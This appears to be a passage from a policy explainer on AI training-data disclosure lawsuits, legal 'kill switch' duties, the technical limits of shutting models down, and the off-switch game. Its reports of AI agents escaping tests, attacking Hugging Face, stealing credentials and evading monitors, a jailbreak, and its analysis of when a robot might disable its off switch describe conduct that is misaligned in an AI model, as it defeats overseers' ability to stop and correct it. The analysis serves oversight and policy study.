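The judge found the vagueness argument less convincing, because the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of topics, and xAI used the word "dataset", which it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California replied in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also argued that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI still hadn't identified a secret it would have to publish. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University,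 asked the court to use a more relaxed test.

Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI until the main case is decided. Bernal has paused that case until the court rules, and xAI must comply with the law in the meantime.

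California can defend its law against the trade-secrets claim more easily if the law demands little, but that makes it harder to show that the summaries help anyone. OpenAI's 300-word summary reveals no secrets, but it would not help a customer choose a model either. If the state wins by promising to accept summaries like this one, it will keep a law that achieves very little.

The ruling could also affect other laws. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, by supporters of AB 2013 who filed their own brief, warns that a win for xAI on free speech would be a "roadmap" for attacks on SB 53 and New York's law. Those laws may be more vulnerable than AB 2013. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects.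 A developer's account of which catastrophic risks it considers acceptable, which SB 53 arguably requires, is closer to an opinion than a factual disclosure such as the size of a dataset.

### Ways to disclose more without publishing everything

Three proposals try to give rights holders better answers while protecting developers' secrets. The simplest is to disclose the details confidentially to a regulator. The EU already does this in part, since the AI Office can demand the fuller account of training data that developers must keep. But the office does not investigate individual works, and the songwriter cannot see what it receives. Confidential records would help her only if the office, or an independent expert, could search them for her and tell her the result.

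Another possibility is a searchable register. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest a single official website holding all the EU summaries, which would have spared them much of their search. A more ambitious register would let people look up their own works. A developer could store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text, for every 50 tokens it trained on. A songwriter could then submit her lyrics and see whether any fingerprints matched.

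The register would need 200 billion fingerprints for 10 trillion tokens. At eight bytes each, they would take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so storage is not a serious objection. A stronger objection is that a rival could submit millions of web pages, work out the developer's sources and copy them. The register could prevent most of this by limiting the number of searches and requiring some proof of ownership. It would still miss lyrics that someone had retyped differently, and music and pictures would need other methods.

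The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) took a similar approach without a central register. As introduced, it would have let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them the required list of materials. They could have claimed $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater.

The third proposal, which the TRAIN Act would adopt in the United States, is to presume that a developer used a work if the developer cannot or will not produce its records. This gives developers a strong reason to keep complete records, which would let them easily disprove false claims. Without a limit, though, anyone who had posted work online could make a claim. It would be fairer to apply the presumption only when the owner can show that the work was on a site the developer crawled or in a dataset it used, which would also make the list of domains more useful. Even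 then, the presumption would settle only whether the developer copied the work. An American developer could still argue fair use, and a European one could argue that the owner had not opted out in time.

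## What would a legal duty to be able to shut a model down require?

People use "kill switch" for two different legal rules. One requires a developer to keep a shutdown capability, the technical means to stop a model running or cut off access to it. The other lets a government order the developer to use it. A law can contain either rule without the other. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although no American law had required Anthropic to be able to do so. A bill passed by California's Legislature in 2024 would have required developers to keep a shutdown capability, but would not have given any official the power to order its use.

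The two rules also carry different risks. A duty to be able to shut a model down takes engineering time, and developers who publish their weights might be unable to comply because they cannot get them back. A power to order a shutdown can be abused, or used by mistake on a model that hospitals rely on. It is reasonable to support the duty and oppose the power.

### SB 1047's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The bill mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would have covered the successor model in the earlier example, which takes just over 10^26 operations to train and would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour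 for each H100 chip.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but only copies that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies and versions with modest fine-tuning. The developer in the example would have needed to be able to halt the training run, close its API and stop the fine-tuned versions it hosted for customers. If it had sold a bank a copy to run in the bank's own data centre and kept no control over it, the duty would not have covered that copy.

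The bill also required the developer to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If an electricity company used the model to schedule grid repairs, for instance, the developer might have had to warn the company first or switch it to an older model. But the bill did not require anyone to keep a backup.

The developer had to describe in its safety protocol the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, so it both set the conditions and made the decision. Companies that rented customers enough computing power to train a covered model also had to be able to shut down the resources those customers were using.

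### What critics got wrong, and why Newsom vetoed the bill

The most damaging misreading of SB 1047 concerned open-weight models. In August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill would require a kill switch in every model above a certain size, and that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete. By then the shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, so nobody could have used it to delete a model from a programmer's computer. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had already amended an earlier definition, which was easier to misread because it mentioned "all copies and derivative models".

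The bill let the attorney general sue a developer for breaking the law and ask a court for an injunction, but it did not let state officials turn a model off themselves, as some people took "kill switch" to mean. Getting an injunction is much slower than turning a model off directly, and it needs a judge's agreement. Start-ups that built on a large model were unlikely to take on a developer's duties, because a company that fine-tuned one counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

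Li's worry points to a real dilemma, though. If the duty covers only copies the developer controls, developers of open-weight models don't have to shut down copies they can't control, but the duty also excludes the copies that are hardest to stop.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science" and objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes both passages with approval. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

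Newsom did not single out the shutdown duty, and his reasons are weaker against it than against the rest of the bill. If small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to require a shutdown capability for more models. His objection to regulating basic functions has some force against heavy testing rules, because a chatbot that only writes birthday cards may not need heavy testing. But a developer sells the same model for birthday cards and for software engineering, and can't know in advance which use will go wrong.

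### From SB 53 back to the kill switch

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed California's *SB 53*, which has no shutdown duty. It also omits the earlier bill's rules for companies that rent out computing power, its compulsory audits and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Under SB 53, a large developer must keep any promise in its framework to suspend a model that evades monitoring. But the law does not require the developer to make that promise or to be able to suspend a model.

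Newsom changed course after models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. On 18 September 2026, he ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he asked how the state could require a kill switch, have outsiders verify safety frameworks and make companies report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents. The order imposed no duty on developers. Five days later, he named four outside experts to advise the agencies, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) still described the kill switch as only "potential".

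The recommendations, published on 18 November, would require developers to write shutdown protocols for their models and have the protocols verified, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

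Waiting for a company to refuse delays action, but it leaves the first decision to the people who know the model best. It also makes it harder for an official to use the power against a company already dealing with the problem. The law would need to define refusal, because a company that keeps promising a fix "within hours" has not refused but may not be containing the problem.

California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", so a shutdown bill may be introduced within weeks.

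### Which companies would the AI Kill Switch Act cover?

The most detailed American text is a federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would give the main role to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

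The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. At the same chip price, that sum pays for about 7 × 10^25 operations. The bill would not cover the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which used about $50 million of computing power, but it would cover the model's successor, which used about $140 million. Unlike SB 1047, however, the bill does not fix the date for measuring the price. If prices halved and the department used the new ones, the successor would be valued at $70 million and would no longer be covered, though it would be no less dangerous.

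The duties would apply to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. They would apply only if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A developer that only publishes weights for download would probably be exempt too, because a download is not much like a hosted service.

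The revenue test creates a problem for new models. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027 and earns $3 billion from it by December. The model earned nothing in 2026, so if "such technology" means the individual model, the company would have no duties for it until January 2028. By then, the model may well have been replaced.

The bill is better read as extending the shutdown duty to a company's new models once an older model has earned it $500 million. The company is then a "covered entity", and the duty applies to any "covered technology of such covered entity". An established developer would therefore probably have to be able to shut down its latest model from the first day, while a new laboratory would have no duty for its first model, however capable, until the January after its revenue passed $500 million. CISA could correct this, since the bill requires it to update both definitions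 within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

### What would a company have to be able to do?

CISA would write rules requiring each company to be able to:

- stop inference, so that the model no longer produces output;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not explain how the last item differs from the first. The last item might include deleting running copies or cutting power to the servers. The list omits training, even though SB 1047 included it and a model can act on other computers while it is being trained to use tools.

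The third item could be the most useful in practice, because most misuse comes from a few accounts. It is also the most open to abuse, since an account could qualify merely because the department thinks it might violate the company's terms of service, which a government should not be enforcing. However, the company would only have to be able to suspend such accounts, and the department could order it to do so only after a covered incident.

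CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, matched to how serious and immediate the risk is, such as slowing the model down, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. In the hospital example, the developer could turn off the model's ability to run code while leaving the patients' chatbot working. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this graduated response as something the act would "authorize and establish". The bill's text only requires CISA to consider such a system, along with the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, so CISA could decide against one.

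It is also unclear which copies of a model the duty covers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer that licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes them and runs a hacking agent on rented servers. The developer has no operational control over that agent, and SB 1047's definition would clearly have excluded it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it is unclear whether the developer would have to be able to stop the agent, and the firm running it probably earns too little to have any duty. Congress should settle this in the Act's text. Otherwise, developers will learn what the duty covers only after such an agent has caused harm.

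### When could the department order a shutdown?

The department could act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
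- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so the bill would cover warning signs that SB 53 misses. The fourth kind may be far too broad, because the bill gives serious examples, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them. Read literally, the definition includes a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, since it has pursued an unintended goal. Developers could have to report thousands of trivial events.

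A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, even before the company reports it.

Suppose the department orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company must preserve the weights and activity records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the department to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. The department has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request counts as refused. By the following Monday, the company may have lost a week's business without any outside review of the decision.

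The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not stop it from asking that court to suspend the order sooner. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and does not require the department to review it. If an order lapsed after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it, the department could still act quickly and a mistake would do less damage.

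The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so paying the higher fine might be cheaper than switching off its main product. The attorney general could also go to court to stop the company, which would probably be a more effective threat than the fine. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days.

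The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If the bill lapses, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

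### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face attack?

The bill would probably have given the department no power to act in either the attack on Hugging Face or the Fable 5 jailbreak, both in 2026, though Lieu's office says it addresses the problems behind them.

The Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own hacking tests, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". There is a reasonable argument that the exclusion does not apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left that environment when they ran commands on another company's servers, even though the test was still running.

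But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI was running a set series of scored tasks, so a court could easily call the attack structured testing that went wrong. The wording favours OpenAI, though the sponsors plainly meant the bill to cover the attack.

OpenAI could also have argued that the bill did not cover the research model that did most of the damage, because it had never released that model. The bill's coverage tests refer to technology that a company offers to others. OpenAI would probably still be a covered entity because of its other models, so this argument works only if each model has to meet the tests separately. It would not help with GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which selected partners were already using.

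Even if the bill had applied, it would have changed little in July. OpenAI could already stop its own tests but did not realise that it needed to, and its report would not have been due until 4 August, three weeks after the intrusion ended. The exclusion is still worth narrowing. Companies should be free to provoke bad behaviour inside a test without reporting every instance, but the reason for the exclusion no longer applies once a model reaches someone else's computers.

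### Would it have applied to the Fable 5 jailbreak?

In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). With the safeguards bypassed, the model would find security flaws and show how to exploit them.

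The model did what its users asked, although Anthropic had trained it to refuse such requests. None of the four kinds of incident fits this well. Nobody interfered with an instruction to shut down, the reports mention no deaths or large losses, and the model did not hide anything from its monitors.

The department's best argument would be that the model behaved "contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a high-stakes context, which is one of the bill's examples of lost control. This argument seems weak, because the example has to be a case of the system pursuing an unintended goal, and a jailbroken model is usually serving its user's goal. If the department won this argument, almost every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control. Anthropic could also reply that the researchers had been testing the model, which would make the exclusion relevant again.

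The bill lets the department order a shutdown only after an incident, but in June the government was worried about what someone might do next. It would probably have had to use export law again, which Lieu's office calls awkward. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophic harm. However, the bill mentions credible risk only in the passage about measures that companies might have to prepare.

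Other proposals would allow action before harm occurs, as the FRONTIER Act does with its power over imminent catastrophic risks. An outline of the SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House released on 19 November, includes emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* from Bureau of AI, a website on managing AI risks. Bureau of AI objects that applying this phrase or California's "emergency" is a matter of judgement, and that the evidence needed to meet either standard is not stated. A power to prevent harm will always need some judgement, but legislators could require written reasons and name the kinds of evidence that count, such as a repeatable test in which the model breaks into a well-defended network.

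### The EU's two separate rules

EU law already contains a related power and a related duty, but they apply to different things. The power is in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply, up to the usual 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, the same as the penalty for 30 days of non-compliance under the AI Kill Switch Act.

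The Commission may have a model withdrawn where this is "necessary and appropriate". Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, which is odd, since withdrawal is the harsher step. The Commission could in theory withdraw a model over missing paperwork, but it would struggle to convince a court that this was proportionate.

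Suppose the developer in the earlier example releases its hacking model in the EU and criminals keep getting past the filter. The AI Office could evaluate the model and open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to limit the model to vetted security firms, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. If it offers nothing, the Commission can ask it to withdraw the model. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. It can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but it must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

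Article 93 covers only the EU market, so a developer that withdrew its model there could still sell it in the United States or use it in its own research. The Act also does not expressly require developers of general-purpose models to be able to shut them down. The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model, but it does not require a shutdown switch.

Article 14 of the Act requires something like an off switch for high-risk AI systems. The builder must design the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Like most other high-risk rules, this duty does not apply yet.

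If a recruitment firm ranks job applicants with a tool built on a rented model, and the tool starts rejecting everyone over 50, Article 14 requires that the staff member in charge be able to stop it. Stopping the tool ends the ranking at that firm, but the underlying model keeps running for every other customer, and no official is involved in the decision. Article 14 deals with everyday failures of a particular product and would be of little use against a model attacking hospitals through thousands of accounts.

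### The rules and proposals compared

| Law or proposal | What the company must be able to do | Trigger for a shutdown | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Stop training and all copies it controls | Conditions in the developer's own protocol | Developer; a court, if the attorney general wins an injunction | Ordinary appeal against an injunction |
| SB 53 | No shutdown duty | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Developer | None needed |
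| California recommendations, November 2026 | Follow a verified shutdown protocol and demonstrate that it works | An emergency, if the company refuses to act | State officials | For legislators to settle |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Stop inference, end access, suspend accounts, shut down | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Petition within 48 hours, without a stay; federal appeals court within 60 days |
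| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No separate shutdown duty | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | EU General Court; no automatic suspension |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Build a stop function into each high-risk system | The overseer's own judgement | Person overseeing the system | None needed |

None of the American texts sets a time limit for stopping a model. SB 1047 required a developer to be able to do so "promptly", and the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the timing to CISA. Speed is essential, since a shutdown that took a day would have come too late at Hugging Face. The rules could, for example, require a developer to stop every copy it hosts within an hour, and to prove it can in regular drills with an outside observer.

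Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act, which has detailed rules on petitions and fines but requires no drill before an emergency. It fits California's recommendations less well, because they would require developers to show in advance that their shutdown works.

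## Can a model in use be switched off?

A developer can stop a model on servers it controls, usually within hours and sometimes within minutes, but it cannot stop copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, says a local switch is "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable". He says doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

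### From one account to the chips

A model can be stopped at many points, from a single user's account to the power supply. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that each point has its own owner, who may not be the developer. The speeds below are rough estimates for an owner who already knows what to stop.

| Point of control | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What keeps running |
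|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's account | Developer, or a company reselling access | Minutes | The same person's other accounts |
| An agent's passwords and access keys | Organisation whose systems the agent uses | Minutes | The agent, and any other access it has obtained |
| One capability, such as running code | Developer or deployer | Minutes to hours | The rest of the model, and tools on customers' own computers |
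| The developer's hosted service | Developer | Hours | Copies at cloud partners, and downloaded or stolen copies |
| Copies run by cloud partners | Cloud company, under its contract with the developer | Hours, or longer if the two disagree | Copies held by anyone else |
| A training run or internal test | Developer | Minutes | Saved versions of the model, and anything it started on other computers |
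| The chips | Data-centre operator | Seconds, by cutting the power | Copies in other data centres |

In the earlier example of the attack on a hospital, the developer could close the criminals' account in minutes, but the criminals might open another under a false name. The developer could then stop the model from running code for any customer. Even that might not be enough, because many customers use their own software to carry out the commands the model writes. To stop those customers, the developer would have to block the model's replies.

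Revoking passwords works better when the organisation using an agent is also the one in danger. If a bank's agent starts paying the wrong suppliers, the bank can cancel its access to the payment system. The agent keeps running but can't pay anyone, unless it has obtained other passwords. For example, during the attack on its own systems on 19 July, OpenAI found that an agent had created an administrator account. Staff deleted the account at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping the tests.

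A developer can shut down a whole hosted service quickly. In June, Anthropic shut off two models worldwide by midnight on the day a government letter arrived, according to the essay *The Captured Exception*. Shutdown is more complicated when cloud partners run copies of a model in their own data centres. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. A developer and its partners therefore need to agree in advance who can stop those copies and whom to contact outside working hours.

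Choosing the right switch takes information that may be scarce in an emergency. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would need to know, including where the incident is coming from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that switch. If one customer is misusing a model, shutting off that customer's account is a good place to start. Stopping an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several companies to act together.

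### What have companies built?

OpenAI responded slowly on 19 July. Its security software raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the hacking tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an internal system.

OpenAI has since adopted an emergency procedure for training runs and tests. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring software detects concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the alert of 19 July had triggered this procedure at once, the tests would have stopped at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

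The procedure also changes what happens when staff are unsure. Under the new rule, the staff who let a hacking test continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alarm was false or pause the test. But the time limit starts only when the software detects something, so the procedure doesn't address attacks that the software misses.

OpenAI is also building tools that would let staff halt all tests of a given type at once and would end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company told two members of Congress in September that it was working on automated shutdown. OpenAI eventually aims to have a fully autonomous procedure for severe cases.

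False alarms make it difficult to automate shutdown fully. A monitor that checked a million tasks a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms a day, and a developer that stopped work for each one would get little done. OpenAI's system therefore starts with detectors that need little computing power, which pass suspicious cases to more thorough software. Automatic shutdown would be easiest to justify for events with few innocent explanations, such as an agent in a sealed test reaching the open internet.

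These precautions are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. After the July attack, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later stopped reinforcement learning on its newest commercial models for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. At the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 10,000 H100 chips idle for two weeks would cost $6.7 million.

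Anthropic has focused more on detecting sabotage than on stopping it automatically, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Its software can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. Anthropic tested it on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The software caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. Anthropic had designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch. Still, a shutdown procedure that depends on this kind of software would often start late or not at all.

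Companies that use AI agents can buy software to shut them down. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. This suits the bank in the earlier example, but it can stop only agents that the bank knows about and has connected to the product.

A company may also hesitate to use a working switch. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned", because a company that shuts its system down loses business and falls behind its rivals. OpenAI's 30-minute limit helps by making it harder for tired staff to argue for waiting longer, but it is an internal rule that OpenAI could relax.

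### Where does the developer's control end?

In early November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face for anyone to download and run (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). If Moonshot later discovered that the model had a dangerous ability, it could close its own API and delete the download page, but anyone who already had the files could keep running the model.

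The model's size gives cloud companies some control over its use. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to 问舟 (2026) of the Chinese technology site IT Home. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the compressed version takes 18 of them. That is far beyond a home computer, but renting the chips at $2 an hour each costs only $36 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Most gangs would have to rent, however, and the cloud company could cut them off.

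Cloud companies already suspend customers routinely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates suspension as one of the few enforcement methods that governments could use today. But it is hard to know whom to suspend, because billing records don't show which model is running on a customer's chips. A suspended customer can also move to another provider or spread the work across several. Identity checks on large customers would help, particularly if providers shared warnings about customers they had suspended.

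Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model and block new uploads of the same files. That would slow its spread, because most people download models from a few well-known sites. But a search for exact matches would miss fine-tuned or compressed copies, whose files are different, and people can share copies directly. Removing a dangerous open-weight model from the main platforms is still worthwhile because it stops casual users, who have no copy yet and little reason to look for one elsewhere.

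Stolen weights are harder to deal with because a thief has every reason to hide the copy, and the developer may not know it exists. Turning off the official service would cut off paying customers and leave the thief's copy running. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service with its own data centres, no cloud company can intervene either. Good security before a theft is therefore far more useful than any off switch afterwards.

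Who can switch off a model depends more on who operates the servers than on which country they are in. An American cloud company can switch off its own machines in Frankfurt from Seattle. If a Chinese company runs Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own data centre in Shanghai, only that company or the Chinese government could stop that copy.

A model might also copy itself to other computers without permission. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres, but expresses doubt about whether it would be feasible once the system had spread widely. The drastic options it lists for research include turning off parts of the electricity grid. For now, the best models are less likely to spread this way than smaller ones, because a model that needs 18 data-centre chips can't run on an office laptop.

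### Could chips require a licence to run?

Some researchers want to build the off switch into the chips, so that it would also work on open and stolen models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that need a regularly renewed operating licence (CNAS, 2024). In a typical design, an authority signs each licence with a secret digital key. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount of permitted use to an internal counter. If the counter reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

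In one design, which Ansari attributes to RAND, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance, so a day's work would take more than three months. Another design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic, so an attacker could not defeat the protection by disabling just one.

A licence would act on the chip regardless of which model was running. That is useful against stolen weights, but it would also stop a weather forecast or a drug simulation on the same machine. If licences were renewed monthly, a dangerous model could run for up to a month after the authority decided to stop it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips should need a message every minute. That would be fast enough for an emergency, but a broken internet connection could then shut down a data centre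 whose operator had done nothing wrong.

Ansari classifies chip off-switches as plausible but lacking working prototypes, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of on-chip control. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take a further four years. If work began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035, and older chips would still run without a licence.

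Some of the technology needed to build controls into AI chips already exists. Nvidia's H100 can verify that its firmware is genuine, and Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But CNAS warned that companies don't usually design such products to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that the chips would also have to protect their owners' private data and trade secrets.

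Congress is closer to passing the more modest Chip Security Act, which would make exporters of advanced chips provide a way to check whether someone has smuggled them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which inspections or location signals could satisfy. The quoted text does not require a switch. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but its member Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

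Location checks are easier than licences because they rely on simple physics. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could help authorities find a data centre, but someone would still have to go there and turn it off.

The strongest objection to chip licences is that they would give attackers a very valuable target. A thief who stole the signing key could sell licences to smugglers, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down thousands of data centres at once. Governments would also worry about the key's legal holder, since few would want the United States to be able to turn off their countries' computers. One proposed remedy is to require several governments to approve certain operations, but each additional approval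 would slow a shutdown.

### Would a model accept being stopped?

All these methods become less reliable if a model tries to prevent its own shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical game to examine when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human approve it or press the switch. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

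Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A perfect human would approve the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

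Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. With these payoffs, a robot that favours acting should defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is 99% sure of its guess would therefore defer only to a human with an error rate below 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch.

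Designers could try to make a robot defer more often by making it less confident, but a robot that doubts itself more than the evidence warrants is less useful, because it keeps asking about things it could have handled. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and the basic trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability remains.

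The game relies on strong assumptions. The robot's only goal must be to satisfy the human's preferences, and the human must usually know what those are. There is only one decision, waiting has no downside, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn from other sources, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

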